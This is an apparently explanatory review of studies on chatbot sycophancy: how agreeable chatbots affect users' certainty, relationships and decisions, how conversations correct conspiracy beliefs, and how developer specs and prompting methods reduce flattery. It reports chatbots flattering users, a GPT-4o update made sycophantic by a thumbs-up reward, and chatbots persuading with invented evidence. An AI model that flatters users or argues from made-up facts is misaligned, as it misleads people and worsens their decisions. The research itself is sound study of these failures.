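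The team also ran one of the few experiments to last longer than a single conversation. It randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where validation could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not reliably more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty didn't grow over the three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, they were just as willing to accept that they might be wrong and no more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots inflated such self-ratings, so this effect may depend on the subject or the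 comparison group, or may not last.

Sycophancy did affect people's relationships. People in the sycophantic group became more inclined than those in the neutral group to take personal problems to the chatbot instead of friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had discussed their problem enough.

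This could harm people's judgment indirectly, because a friend who knows both sides of a quarrel has information the chatbot lacks. However, the group with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others, though three weeks may be too short for any loss of outside advice to show. This group also reported stronger intentions to act on what the chatbot had told them. So even if sycophancy doesn't make people more certain, it could lead them to base more decisions on poor advice.

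### A sycophantic chatbot that narrowed differences

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,510 Americans to each make ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists and psychologists often study. In one, participants decided how much of $3 to give a stranger, when the gift would double but might be lost. In others, they decided how to divide money between a savings account and an investment fund, how much tax someone owed, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned.

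Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without talking to anyone and others after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and its ordinary instructions were meant to imitate ChatGPT. An extra-sycophantic version had the same instructions plus one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

The ordinary version of the chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it mentioned supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter people in all 30 tasks. To measure the effect of this, the study compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy makes people more extreme, the two groups' choices should be further apart than they would be without a chatbot.

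| Chatbot | Considerations that supported the user | Distance between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary instructions | 62% | 0.81 |
| Extra-sycophantic instructions | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the distance between the groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Making it more sycophantic removed nearly all of this benefit but didn't reliably leave the groups further apart than using no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the distance.

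The estimate of 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks had only two possible answers, and anything that makes people's choices more random in such tasks tends to bring the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's confidence in one of the answers for these tasks instead of their choices, the overall effect fell to 0.13. The distance between the groups still shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. It grew by a marginally reliable amount in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

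People's judgments can converge without improving. In the tasks that had a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot, a small but real gain. Other tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer, and in those both groups may simply have moved towards whatever the chatbot treats as normal. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions a similar argument by the *Financial Times*'s data editor, that chatbots tend to steer people towards mainstream and expert opinion. This would moderate eccentric views whether they were right or wrong.

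### How could slanted advice bring people together?

Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users learn from the chatbot's advice and discount the flattery they expect. Suppose the shop owner wants to spend 80% of the remaining budget on branding, and a business partner wants to spend 20%. They separately consult a chatbot whose information supports 50%. It shifts its answer 10 points towards whoever is asking, so it tells the owner 60% and the partner 40%.

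If the owner and the partner both know about the shift, they can each work out that the chatbot's information points to 50%. If each then settles halfway between 50% and their original figure, the owner will choose 65% and the partner 35%, which narrows the gap between them from 60 points to 30. The same would happen with a much larger shift, as long as they expected it. The table shows what happens in this simplified example when their expectations are wrong.

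| Shift they expect | Actual shift | Owner hears | Owner chooses | Partner chooses | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 60% | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 10 points | 30 points | 80% | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| None | 10 points | 60% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| None | 40 points | 90% | 85% | 15% | 70 points |

The second row resembles the extra-sycophantic chatbot, which flattered people more than they were used to and so helped them less. In the last row, the owner and partner end up further apart than they began because they take strongly slanted advice at face value.

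The third row is a problem for the theory. The owner and partner don't discount the advice at all, yet they still move closer together, because even the slanted advice is less extreme than what each had in mind. People's choices could therefore converge without anyone seeing through the flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence that people allow for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, which is what we would expect if experience teaches people how much to discount that agreement. But these participants also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. Other studies suggest that people often don't notice the slant. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and participants in the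 experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described chatbots that echoed them as "objective" or "fair". Some people may discount flattery out of habit without thinking of the chatbot as biased, but no experiment described here tested this.

There is stronger evidence that people extract information from the chatbot. Besides becoming more accurate, people converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. In tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

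People who chatted for longer did not converge more, and neither did those whose chatbot asked more questions. This is weak evidence against the idea that a chatbot helps mainly by giving people time to reflect. There was also no sign that supportive remarks made people more receptive to opposing arguments. All of these are correlations within conversations, and what people wrote partly determined what the chatbot said.

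The simulated users who spiralled into false beliefs didn't allow for the chatbot's slant unless they were warned. They also talked for up to 100 rounds, while people in this experiment exchanged about nine messages per decision. The average result of such short conversations is weak evidence about the risk to a small minority of people in very long ones.

### Why the experiments disagree

Grouping the results by what the researchers compared removes much of the apparent conflict.

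| Comparison | Study and outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot or an unrelated chat | Rathje and colleagues: political extremity | No reliable increase |
| | Conlon and Schwardmann: distance between choices | 0.22 standard deviations smaller |
| Chatbot told to agree, with no chatbot or an unrelated chat | Rathje and colleagues: political extremity | 2.68 points higher |
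| | Conlon and Schwardmann: distance between choices | No reliable change |
| Chatbot told to agree, with a neutral one | Ibrahim and colleagues: certainty, and blame for the other person | No reliable difference |
| Chatbot told to agree, with one told to disagree | Rathje and colleagues: political extremity | About 5 points higher |
| | Cheng and colleagues: feeling in the right | 1 to 2 points higher, out of 7 |

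In the studies that compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, the chatbot didn't make people more extreme on average. In every study that compared an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one, people were surer or more extreme after talking to the agreeing one. The main conflict is between the third and fourth rows, since a chatbot instructed to agree made political opinions more extreme, while one with similar instructions did not move people's economic decisions further apart.

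The strength of the instructions may explain part of this. Even the extra-sycophantic chatbot in the economic experiment devoted nearly a quarter of its points to the other side. Across the tasks and both versions of the chatbot, each percentage-point increase in the share of supporting points went with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that relationship stayed linear, a chatbot would start to push people apart once about 80% of its points supported them, and one that gave only supporting points would widen the distance by about 0.2 standard deviations. This extrapolation goes beyond what Conlon and Schwardmann tested, but the political chatbots that gave one-sided facts may well have been in that range.

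The strength of the agreement can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues made their live chatbot about as approving as the products people already use. The subject probably matters too. A chatbot can often tell users something useful they didn't know about tax bands or investment risk. In a quarrel, it usually has only the user's account. If that account leaves out the other person's reasons, the chatbot can only guess at them, so the user has much less to learn from it. By this reasoning, agreement should do the most harm when the chatbot's only information comes from the user.

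Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found no reliable difference between moral and other tasks, or tasks with and without a correct answer. But a moral task in their experiment might be dividing a few dollars with a stranger, and people had no history with that stranger and no self-image to protect. The researchers acknowledge that flattery might be more harmful on subjects closer to people's identity.

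The shop owner's question about the logo falls between these cases. A chatbot has a good deal of general information about why sales rise, so the owner could learn from it even if it was too agreeable. But its only information about this shop is what the owner has typed, so it can't take the price cut into account if the owner hasn't mentioned it.

The studies also measured different outcomes, and only some of these clearly show whether people's judgments got better or worse. A more extreme opinion on gun control isn't necessarily wrong, and neither is a stronger belief that one was right in a real quarrel. In the economic experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate and more confident on questions with a correct answer. It also made them more confident on matters of preference, where no one can check whether the confidence was deserved.

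### Do people want more flattery?

If users reward sycophancy, companies have a reason to supply it even when it does harm. Studies consistently find that people prefer an agreeable chatbot to a disagreeable one. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated approving replies as better, trusted them more and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them.

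Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the most popular, chosen 54.6% of the time. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

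Braden Hall and William Hart found a similar split in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. According to Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. With the challenging one, they wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts further and felt they had learned more.

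The default chatbot affected people's enjoyment and how much effort they put into thinking in much the same way as the validating one. This seems to contradict the political experiment, in which GPT-4o behaved differently from a version told to agree. But Hall and Hart measured how people felt and how much they wrote, not whether their opinions changed or their decisions improved. A default chatbot could be as pleasant as a validating one, and prompt as little thought, while still mentioning enough opposing points to keep opinions from becoming more extreme. The topics also differed, and a model may be more likely to give both sides on gun control than on a user's relationship.

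Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people want more sycophancy than they already get. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again, knowing that their answer might count. Participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. All three differences were tiny, and the last was only marginally reliable, but there was no sign that people wanted more sycophancy.

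These results are compatible if ordinary chatbots already agree with users about as much as most people like. People would then reject a challenging chatbot because it agrees too little, and gain nothing from one that agrees more. The purpose of the conversation may also matter. Someone trying to earn a bonus has a reason to prefer useful advice, while someone upset about a relationship may mainly want to feel understood.

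The market shows a similar balance so far. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but most were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024. The test covered only first replies to economic questions, so it could miss changes in how models respond to personal problems or later in a conversation.

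Companies can also make a chatbot more agreeable than they intend. Lee recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. One cause OpenAI identified was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

People in the economic experiment most wanted a chatbot's help with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and wanted it less for moral tasks. But in a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 44.1% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

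## What makes people correct a mistaken belief?

Chatbots that agree too much seem to do less harm when they also mention some opposing points. This suggests that people correct a mistaken belief mainly because a reply gives them new information. But a reply that changes someone's mind may also restate their view, include a question and have a friendly tone, and any of these could be why it worked.

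In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate such ingredients by removing them one at a time. They studied belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought no brief conversation could change for long. In 2024, Costello's team had found that talking to an AI lowered such beliefs considerably, and that the change lasted at least two months. The new experiments, with 2,193 American adults, tested why these conversations worked.

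### Removing one ingredient at a time

Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, then wrote about the evidence for it. A language model restated the theory in one sentence, and the person rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose rating was at least 50. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which had instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong, and rated the same sentence again.

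In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,290 people to this full dialogue or to one of seven variations.

| Version | People | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| The chatbot informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
| The chatbot keeps its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| The person knows that the chatbot will try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
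| The person expects a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| The person rates the belief before writing about the evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| The rated sentence leaves out the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| The chatbot persuades without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the full dialogue. In that version, the chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The 3.8-point fall in belief probably overstates its effect, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later group that only discussed an unrelated topic.

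The other versions help show how much warmth contributed. When the chatbot was instructed to inform people, it gave about as much evidence as in the full dialogue but made much less effort to build rapport, for example by validating the person or looking for common ground. The version with short replies was also less friendly, and its replies were about half as long. Both versions reduced belief at least as much as the full dialogue did. The chatbot that could not use facts was as friendly as the one in the full dialogue but reduced belief little. However, no version was rude or contemptuous, so the experiment shows only that a chatbot can drop much of its friendliness without becoming noticeably less persuasive.

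The instructions for the last version ruled out counterarguments, alternative explanations and critical thinking as well as facts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new information from that of good reasoning about information people already had, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared individual conversations and found that belief fell further when the chatbot's first message contained more evidence and rebuttal, or cited more sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because what people wrote partly determined how the chatbot replied. It also grouped Socratic questions with rapport, so it provides little evidence about the effect of questions alone.

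### What the experiment could have missed

Most of the versions did not differ reliably from the full dialogue, but the groups were too small to detect modest differences. Each of these comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5.8 to 6.8 points, which is 53 to 63% of the full dialogue's effect. Leaving something out of the dialogue could therefore have reduced the effect by a quarter or more without producing a reliable difference.

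The effects of some versions are estimated more precisely than others. The informing chatbot could have lowered belief by up to 3.7 points less than the full dialogue, or up to 4.9 points more. Warning people that the chatbot would try to persuade them might have removed slightly more than half the effect, though that is unlikely. Combining the six versions that kept the facts gives a more precise estimate. On average they lowered belief by 0.6 points more than the full dialogue, and the results are hard to reconcile with an average effect more than about 2 points smaller than the full dialogue's.

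One of these versions tested whether writing about a belief changes it. Research on explanation suggests that writing could strengthen a belief or weaken it, since people might talk themselves further into a theory or notice that they have little evidence for it. People who first rated their belief before writing about their evidence averaged 82.5, and those who first rated it afterwards averaged 80.5. This difference could easily be due to chance, and belief then fell by about the same amount in both groups. But everyone wrote about their evidence before the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing made them easier or harder to persuade.

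### Is a conversation necessary?

The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and compared three groups totaling 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the group that had the full dialogue, by 11.8 points in the group that read a single message from the chatbot and couldn't reply, and by 1.4 points in the group that discussed firefighters, American health care, or whether cats or dogs make better companions.

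Compared with the unrelated conversation, the single message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101%. The difference between the message and the dialogue was not statistically reliable. However, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points, or 35% of the effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. A conversation probably adds something, but one message can produce most of the change.

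The message was tailored to the reasons the person had given, so the chatbot had to know those reasons first. This suggests that questions and restatements can be useful, even if they change few minds by themselves. The shop owner from the earlier examples may believe in the new logo because sales rose, because customers praised it or because a competitor had a similar success. A fact about nearby shops addresses the first reason but not the second. A chatbot that asks for the owner's reasons and repeats them accurately is more likely to choose a fact that addresses them.

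The group that had the unrelated conversation had also written out their theory and evidence and seen the language model's restatement. Their belief hardly changed afterwards, but they first rated it after seeing the restatement, so that rating would already have included any immediate effect. Costello and colleagues also had no group in which the chatbot spent the whole conversation restating people's theories, which would have been a much better test of reflecting people's ideas back.

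The full dialogue weakened most people's beliefs without reversing them. Average confidence was still 65.9 afterwards, and 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI, but even among those with fairly low trust, belief fell by 10.7 points more than in the comparison group. The effect seemed somewhat smaller for beliefs that were very important to people (9.8 points, versus 14.7 for less important ones), though the difference could be due to chance.

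Lowering someone's belief in a conspiracy theory doesn't always correct a mistake, because some conspiracies are real. In nearly every version, the chatbot was told to argue against whatever theory the person named. A chatbot told to describe the key evidence and explain why particular claims were true or false is a better model for an assistant whose user may be right. It lowered belief about as much as the chatbot told to persuade.

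### When a question leaves people guessing

If people correct mistaken beliefs mainly because they learn new facts, a chatbot that only asks questions may not help much. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of giving advice. In the study, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice and revise their answers. One style stated the most important fact directly, another reasoned through the evidence step by step, and a third asked a Socratic question about something that was missing.

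People revised their answers least often after a Socratic question, 62.8% of the time, compared with 79.8% after the direct statement. These figures are too high to include only switches between "true" and "false", so they probably also include changes in how sure people were.

The study also reports the net share of revisions that moved towards the correct answer, which is the percentage that moved towards it minus the percentage that moved away. After Socratic questions, the net share was 6.7%. About 53 of every 100 revisions moved towards the correct answer and 47 moved away, so people did little better than if they had guessed which way to move. After the direct statement, the net share was 55.8%, with about 78 of every 100 revisions moving towards the correct answer and 22 moving away.

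Socratic questions produced no reliable improvement in accuracy, though people spent about 18 seconds longer on each claim than with the direct statement. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points. Confidence rose after every style of advice, so people given Socratic questions became surer without reliably becoming more accurate.

One of the researchers' examples suggests why. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the Socratic question is "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" Someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike may take the hint, but anyone else learns only that Nike is somehow relevant. The direct advice would state the fact that Knight co-founded Nike. The step-by-step advice supplied facts and also connected them to the claim. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, it explained that the wall had to withstand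 swords and spears, that modern machines probably didn't exist yet, and that the builders mostly used stone, earth and gravel.

This study is much weaker evidence on whether questions in general correct mistaken beliefs than the conspiracy experiments are on whether facts do. Sabouri and colleagues always paired each style of advice with its own five claims, so the claims paired with Socratic questions may just have been harder. People also couldn't answer the questions and get a response, as they could with a tutor. And 26 of the 40 claims were false, so any advice that made people suspicious would tend to raise their scores. This may be why even deliberately absurd advice, such as a description of the noble gases as generous and high-class, seemed to improve accuracy by 17.7 points.

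### Questions that people can answer

Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some people got an AI's explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, while others got the same point phrased as a question. The questions helped people recognise bad logic more than the explanations did, even though the explanations were always correct.

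The most important difference between the two studies is probably whether people had the information they needed. They could spot a logical flaw from the statement itself, and a question could direct their attention to the weak step. But judging the claim about ASICS required a fact that the question left out. The studies also used different claims, questions and measures, and no experiment described here varied only whether people had the necessary information. Still, the explanation fits the research on tutoring, where a question can draw out only what a student knows or can infer.

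The shop owner could face either kind of question. The owner needs no new information to see that the answer to "If sales rose after you changed the logo, does it follow that the logo raised them?" is no. "Did shops that kept their old logos do any worse?" would test the theory better, but the owner probably doesn't know the answer.

A question can prompt people to supply counterevidence from their own knowledge. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) called this "considering the opposite". In one of their experiments, people with strong views on the death penalty read about research that supported their side and research that contradicted it. Such readers tend to find more faults in the research they dislike, and can come away more convinced of their original view. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't help much. It worked better to have them ask themselves, as they read, whether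 they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

The more specific instruction probably helped because people who judge unfairly often think they are being fair, so they don't know what to change when told to be unbiased. Imagining that a study they dislike had found the opposite result lets them check whether a flaw that seems fatal would still seem so. If it would have seemed minor, they have a reason to reconsider.

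A chatbot could ask the shop owner, "If sales had fallen after you changed the logo, would you have blamed the logo?" The owner might reply that sales always fall after the holidays, or that a rival shop had just opened. After giving those reasons, the owner would find it harder to ignore the season and the competition when explaining why sales rose. The chatbot could also ask more directly, "Suppose the logo made no difference. What else could explain the rise?"

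Considering the opposite can't supply facts that a person has forgotten or never knew. The person may also think of a weak alternative, reject it, and feel that their theory has passed a test. The chatbot could reduce this risk by suggesting a plausible alternative of its own.

### Do people dismiss a chatbot that disagrees?

Facts can't correct a mistaken belief if people ignore their source. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in September 2026 that people may discount an AI that disagrees with them. This would be a serious obstacle, since a chatbot has to disagree with users at some point to correct their mistakes.

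In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who used an AI to help diagnose their own symptoms, agreement from the AI raised people's confidence by 0.96 points on the study's scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. Yet people changed their judgments far more after the AI contradicted them than after it agreed, so measuring only confidence would have greatly understated the effect of disagreement. Confidence may have fallen so little because those who adopted the AI's answer were about as confident in it as they had been in their own.

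People can also become less confident. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the odds of this were about five times as high with a chatbot designed to be objective as with an ordinary one. The result is tentative because the overall difference between the chatbots was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. It also doesn't show that people's opinions became more accurate.

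The conspiracy experiments are the best evidence that people don't simply dismiss disagreement. The chatbot openly contradicted beliefs that people held with about 80% confidence, and those beliefs weakened even when people knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. The effect may depend on how much evidence comes with the disagreement. A chatbot that only says "I'm not sure that's right" gives a user little reason to change their mind, but a detailed answer to the user's own reasons is harder to dismiss.

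People may resist an AI less than they resist one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a human or an AI. Those who thought they were talking to a person argued back more and were harder to persuade. Tomaino suggests that each rebuttal requires people to think of another reason for their original view, which strengthens it. They argue less with an AI because they don't expect to change its mind, so they get little satisfaction from trying.

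Other versions of the experiment support this account. When people learned that the AI could be persuaded, or when they had the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The advantage also shrank when people only read a message, because they couldn't argue with either source.

This seems to conflict with the debate version of the conspiracy experiment, in which people expected to try to persuade the chatbot but their beliefs changed about as much as everyone else's. The conflict may not be real, because the debate comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 6.3 points, or 58% of the effect, and so could have missed a moderate loss. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which conspiracy believers changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert. People may argue less with an expert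 than with an ordinary person, or strong evidence may matter more than who presents it.

If Tomaino is right, a chatbot that has just contradicted the shop owner should avoid asking, "Why do you still think it was the logo?", because the owner would have to come up with new reasons for the theory and might become more attached to it.

### Facts that persuade but aren't true

Evidence can also lead people to a mistaken belief, because they often can't tell whether it is accurate. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI's reply. The researchers varied how many facts, statistics and citations the reply contained and how confident it sounded. Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident replies also moved people towards the AI's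 position, but were less likely to make them change sides.

These features make a reply more persuasive whether or not it is correct. Wu and colleagues cite other work by Danry's team in which AI-generated explanations were more persuasive when they presented false claims as true, or true claims as false, than when they were accurate. A chatbot that argues from invented evidence may therefore be very good at changing people's minds.

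A friendly manner can make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the information helped restore some scepticism. In the conspiracy experiments, making the chatbot less friendly had no visible downside, so friendliness may do more to make people accept a chatbot's errors than to help it correct theirs.

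The shop owner should therefore be careful with the most persuasive reply, a detailed report that nearby shops had the same rise in sales. If the chatbot made up the figures, it could talk the owner out of a correct theory. A reminder about last month's price cut might sound less impressive, but the owner can check it against the shop's own records.

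## How can an assistant avoid flattery without dismissing the user?

Developers already instruct chatbots not to flatter users, but it is hard to write an instruction that stops flattery without making the chatbot argumentative. The evidence so far suggests choosing a reply's tone separately from its content. The content should depend mostly on what the user may have gotten wrong, what they know and what they asked for.

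### What developers ask for

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The model should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't take one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

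By this standard, a shop owner asks the chatbot to argue for a position by writing "give me the best case for spending more on branding", but not by writing "the new logo raised our sales".

OpenAI also wants its models to help people reflect without deciding for them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or "overlooked consequences". If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might later regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind.

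An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, says that when people want feedback, the model should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise" (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user shares a definition of the American electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI's preferred answer calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller one could include. OpenAI rejects both a reply that praises the definition without reservation and one that echoes the user's complaint without suggesting specific additions.

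This version also instructed the model never to try to persuade the user. If someone insists that the Earth is flat, the model states only the scientific consensus. If the person gives a reason, such as the horizon looking flat, the model responds to that reason. When the person is willing to talk, this restraint probably does little to reduce the model's effect on their beliefs, since a chatbot instructed to inform people about conspiracy theories changed their beliefs about as much as one instructed to persuade them. But that chatbot gave detailed evidence, and a one-sentence reference to the consensus would probably change beliefs much less.

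Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the Spec because it emphasises character and virtue more than rules. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also offer learning modes, which lead students towards an answer with questions and hints. Users choose to turn these modes on, which is some evidence that they want to work the answer out.

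These documents describe goals that the models don't fully meet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In OpenAI's tests against an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, but those tests covered far more than sycophancy. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On these subjects, a chatbot often has little to go on except the user's account.

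### Instructions that reduce sycophancy

The simplest remedy is to tell a model not to be sycophantic, but this can fail or go too far. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with questions that involved two parties, one of whom was the user. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, overwhelmingly favoured the user whatever its instructions. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user when told to ignore which party the user was, or to estimate what it would have said without knowing. When told not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user.

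This reversal was large, with an average bias against the user of 5.94 logits, or a factor of about 380 in the odds. A model that sides against people because they are the user helps them no more than one that always takes their side. As its title suggests, the study supports hiding the user's identity from the model rather than telling the model to ignore it.

Rephrasing the user's statement as a question works similarly. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. "I'm convinced the new logo raised our sales" should therefore attract more agreement than "Did the new logo raise our sales?" Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that the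 researchers tested 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Turning statements into questions reduced the tendency to agree by 24%.

The model can also do the rephrasing itself. Dubois and colleagues found that having models turn a user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling them not to be sycophantic. This is likely because the question keeps the subject but removes the signs of which answer the user would like.

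The rephrased question should still include any evidence the user has given. If the shop owner's message also mentioned a price cut, "Did the logo raise sales?" would omit relevant evidence. A better version would be "A shop changed its logo and cut its prices, and its sales then rose. What probably caused the rise?", which leaves out only the owner's opinion.

Other instructions may help too. Cheng and colleagues found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. In simulated conversations, an instruction developed at Georgia Tech led to 73.8% fewer replies that affirmed a delusion.

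All of these tests measured only what models wrote, so none showed that people who read the replies made better judgments. For example, a reply could score lower for sycophancy because it hedges more, yet leave the user no better informed.

Some users have devised their own ways to detect or counter flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with deliberately weak business ideas and said it supported them all. Others asked several chatbots the same question, gave the chatbot a more critical persona, or pretended to be someone else. The last method resembles the remedy of hiding which party is the user. These are all users' own accounts of what worked.

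*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested an "objective" assistant on people. The assistant was instructed to correct mistakes directly, admit uncertainty, change its position only for a good reason, and remember that a user repeating a claim more forcefully "is not new evidence". The study found tentative signs that this assistant made people less confident, but didn't show that they became more accurate. The assistant was also instructed to point out flawed assumptions even when the user hadn't asked, which could be tiresome for someone who only wants help with a slogan.

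### Warmth and agreement

It is unclear whether a chatbot that agrees less readily should also stop being warm. Sun and Wang's experiment with 224 people varied agreement and warmth separately. The agreeing chatbots asked for a person's view of self-driving cars, then had instructions to emphasise only the benefits when talking to supporters and only the risks when talking to sceptics. The balanced chatbots gave everyone both sides. Each kind came in a neutral version and a complimentary one, which used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!"

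People then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Agreed with the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The neutral chatbot that agreed with people had the highest average, although it had instructions to present only one side. Removing only the compliments could therefore backfire.

Among the chatbots that gave both sides, the complimentary one scored slightly higher than the neutral one. The difference may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that compliments undermine a balanced reply. Compliments also gave people a stronger sense of talking to someone (4.10 versus 3.56), which was associated with greater trust.

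People reported more annoyance and fault-finding with the balanced chatbots than with the agreeing ones (an average of 2.75 against 2.09, on a scale from 1 to 7). Both averages were low, so most people were apparently not very annoyed. The chatbots' tone made no reliable difference, so a warm manner may not make opposing arguments much easier to hear.

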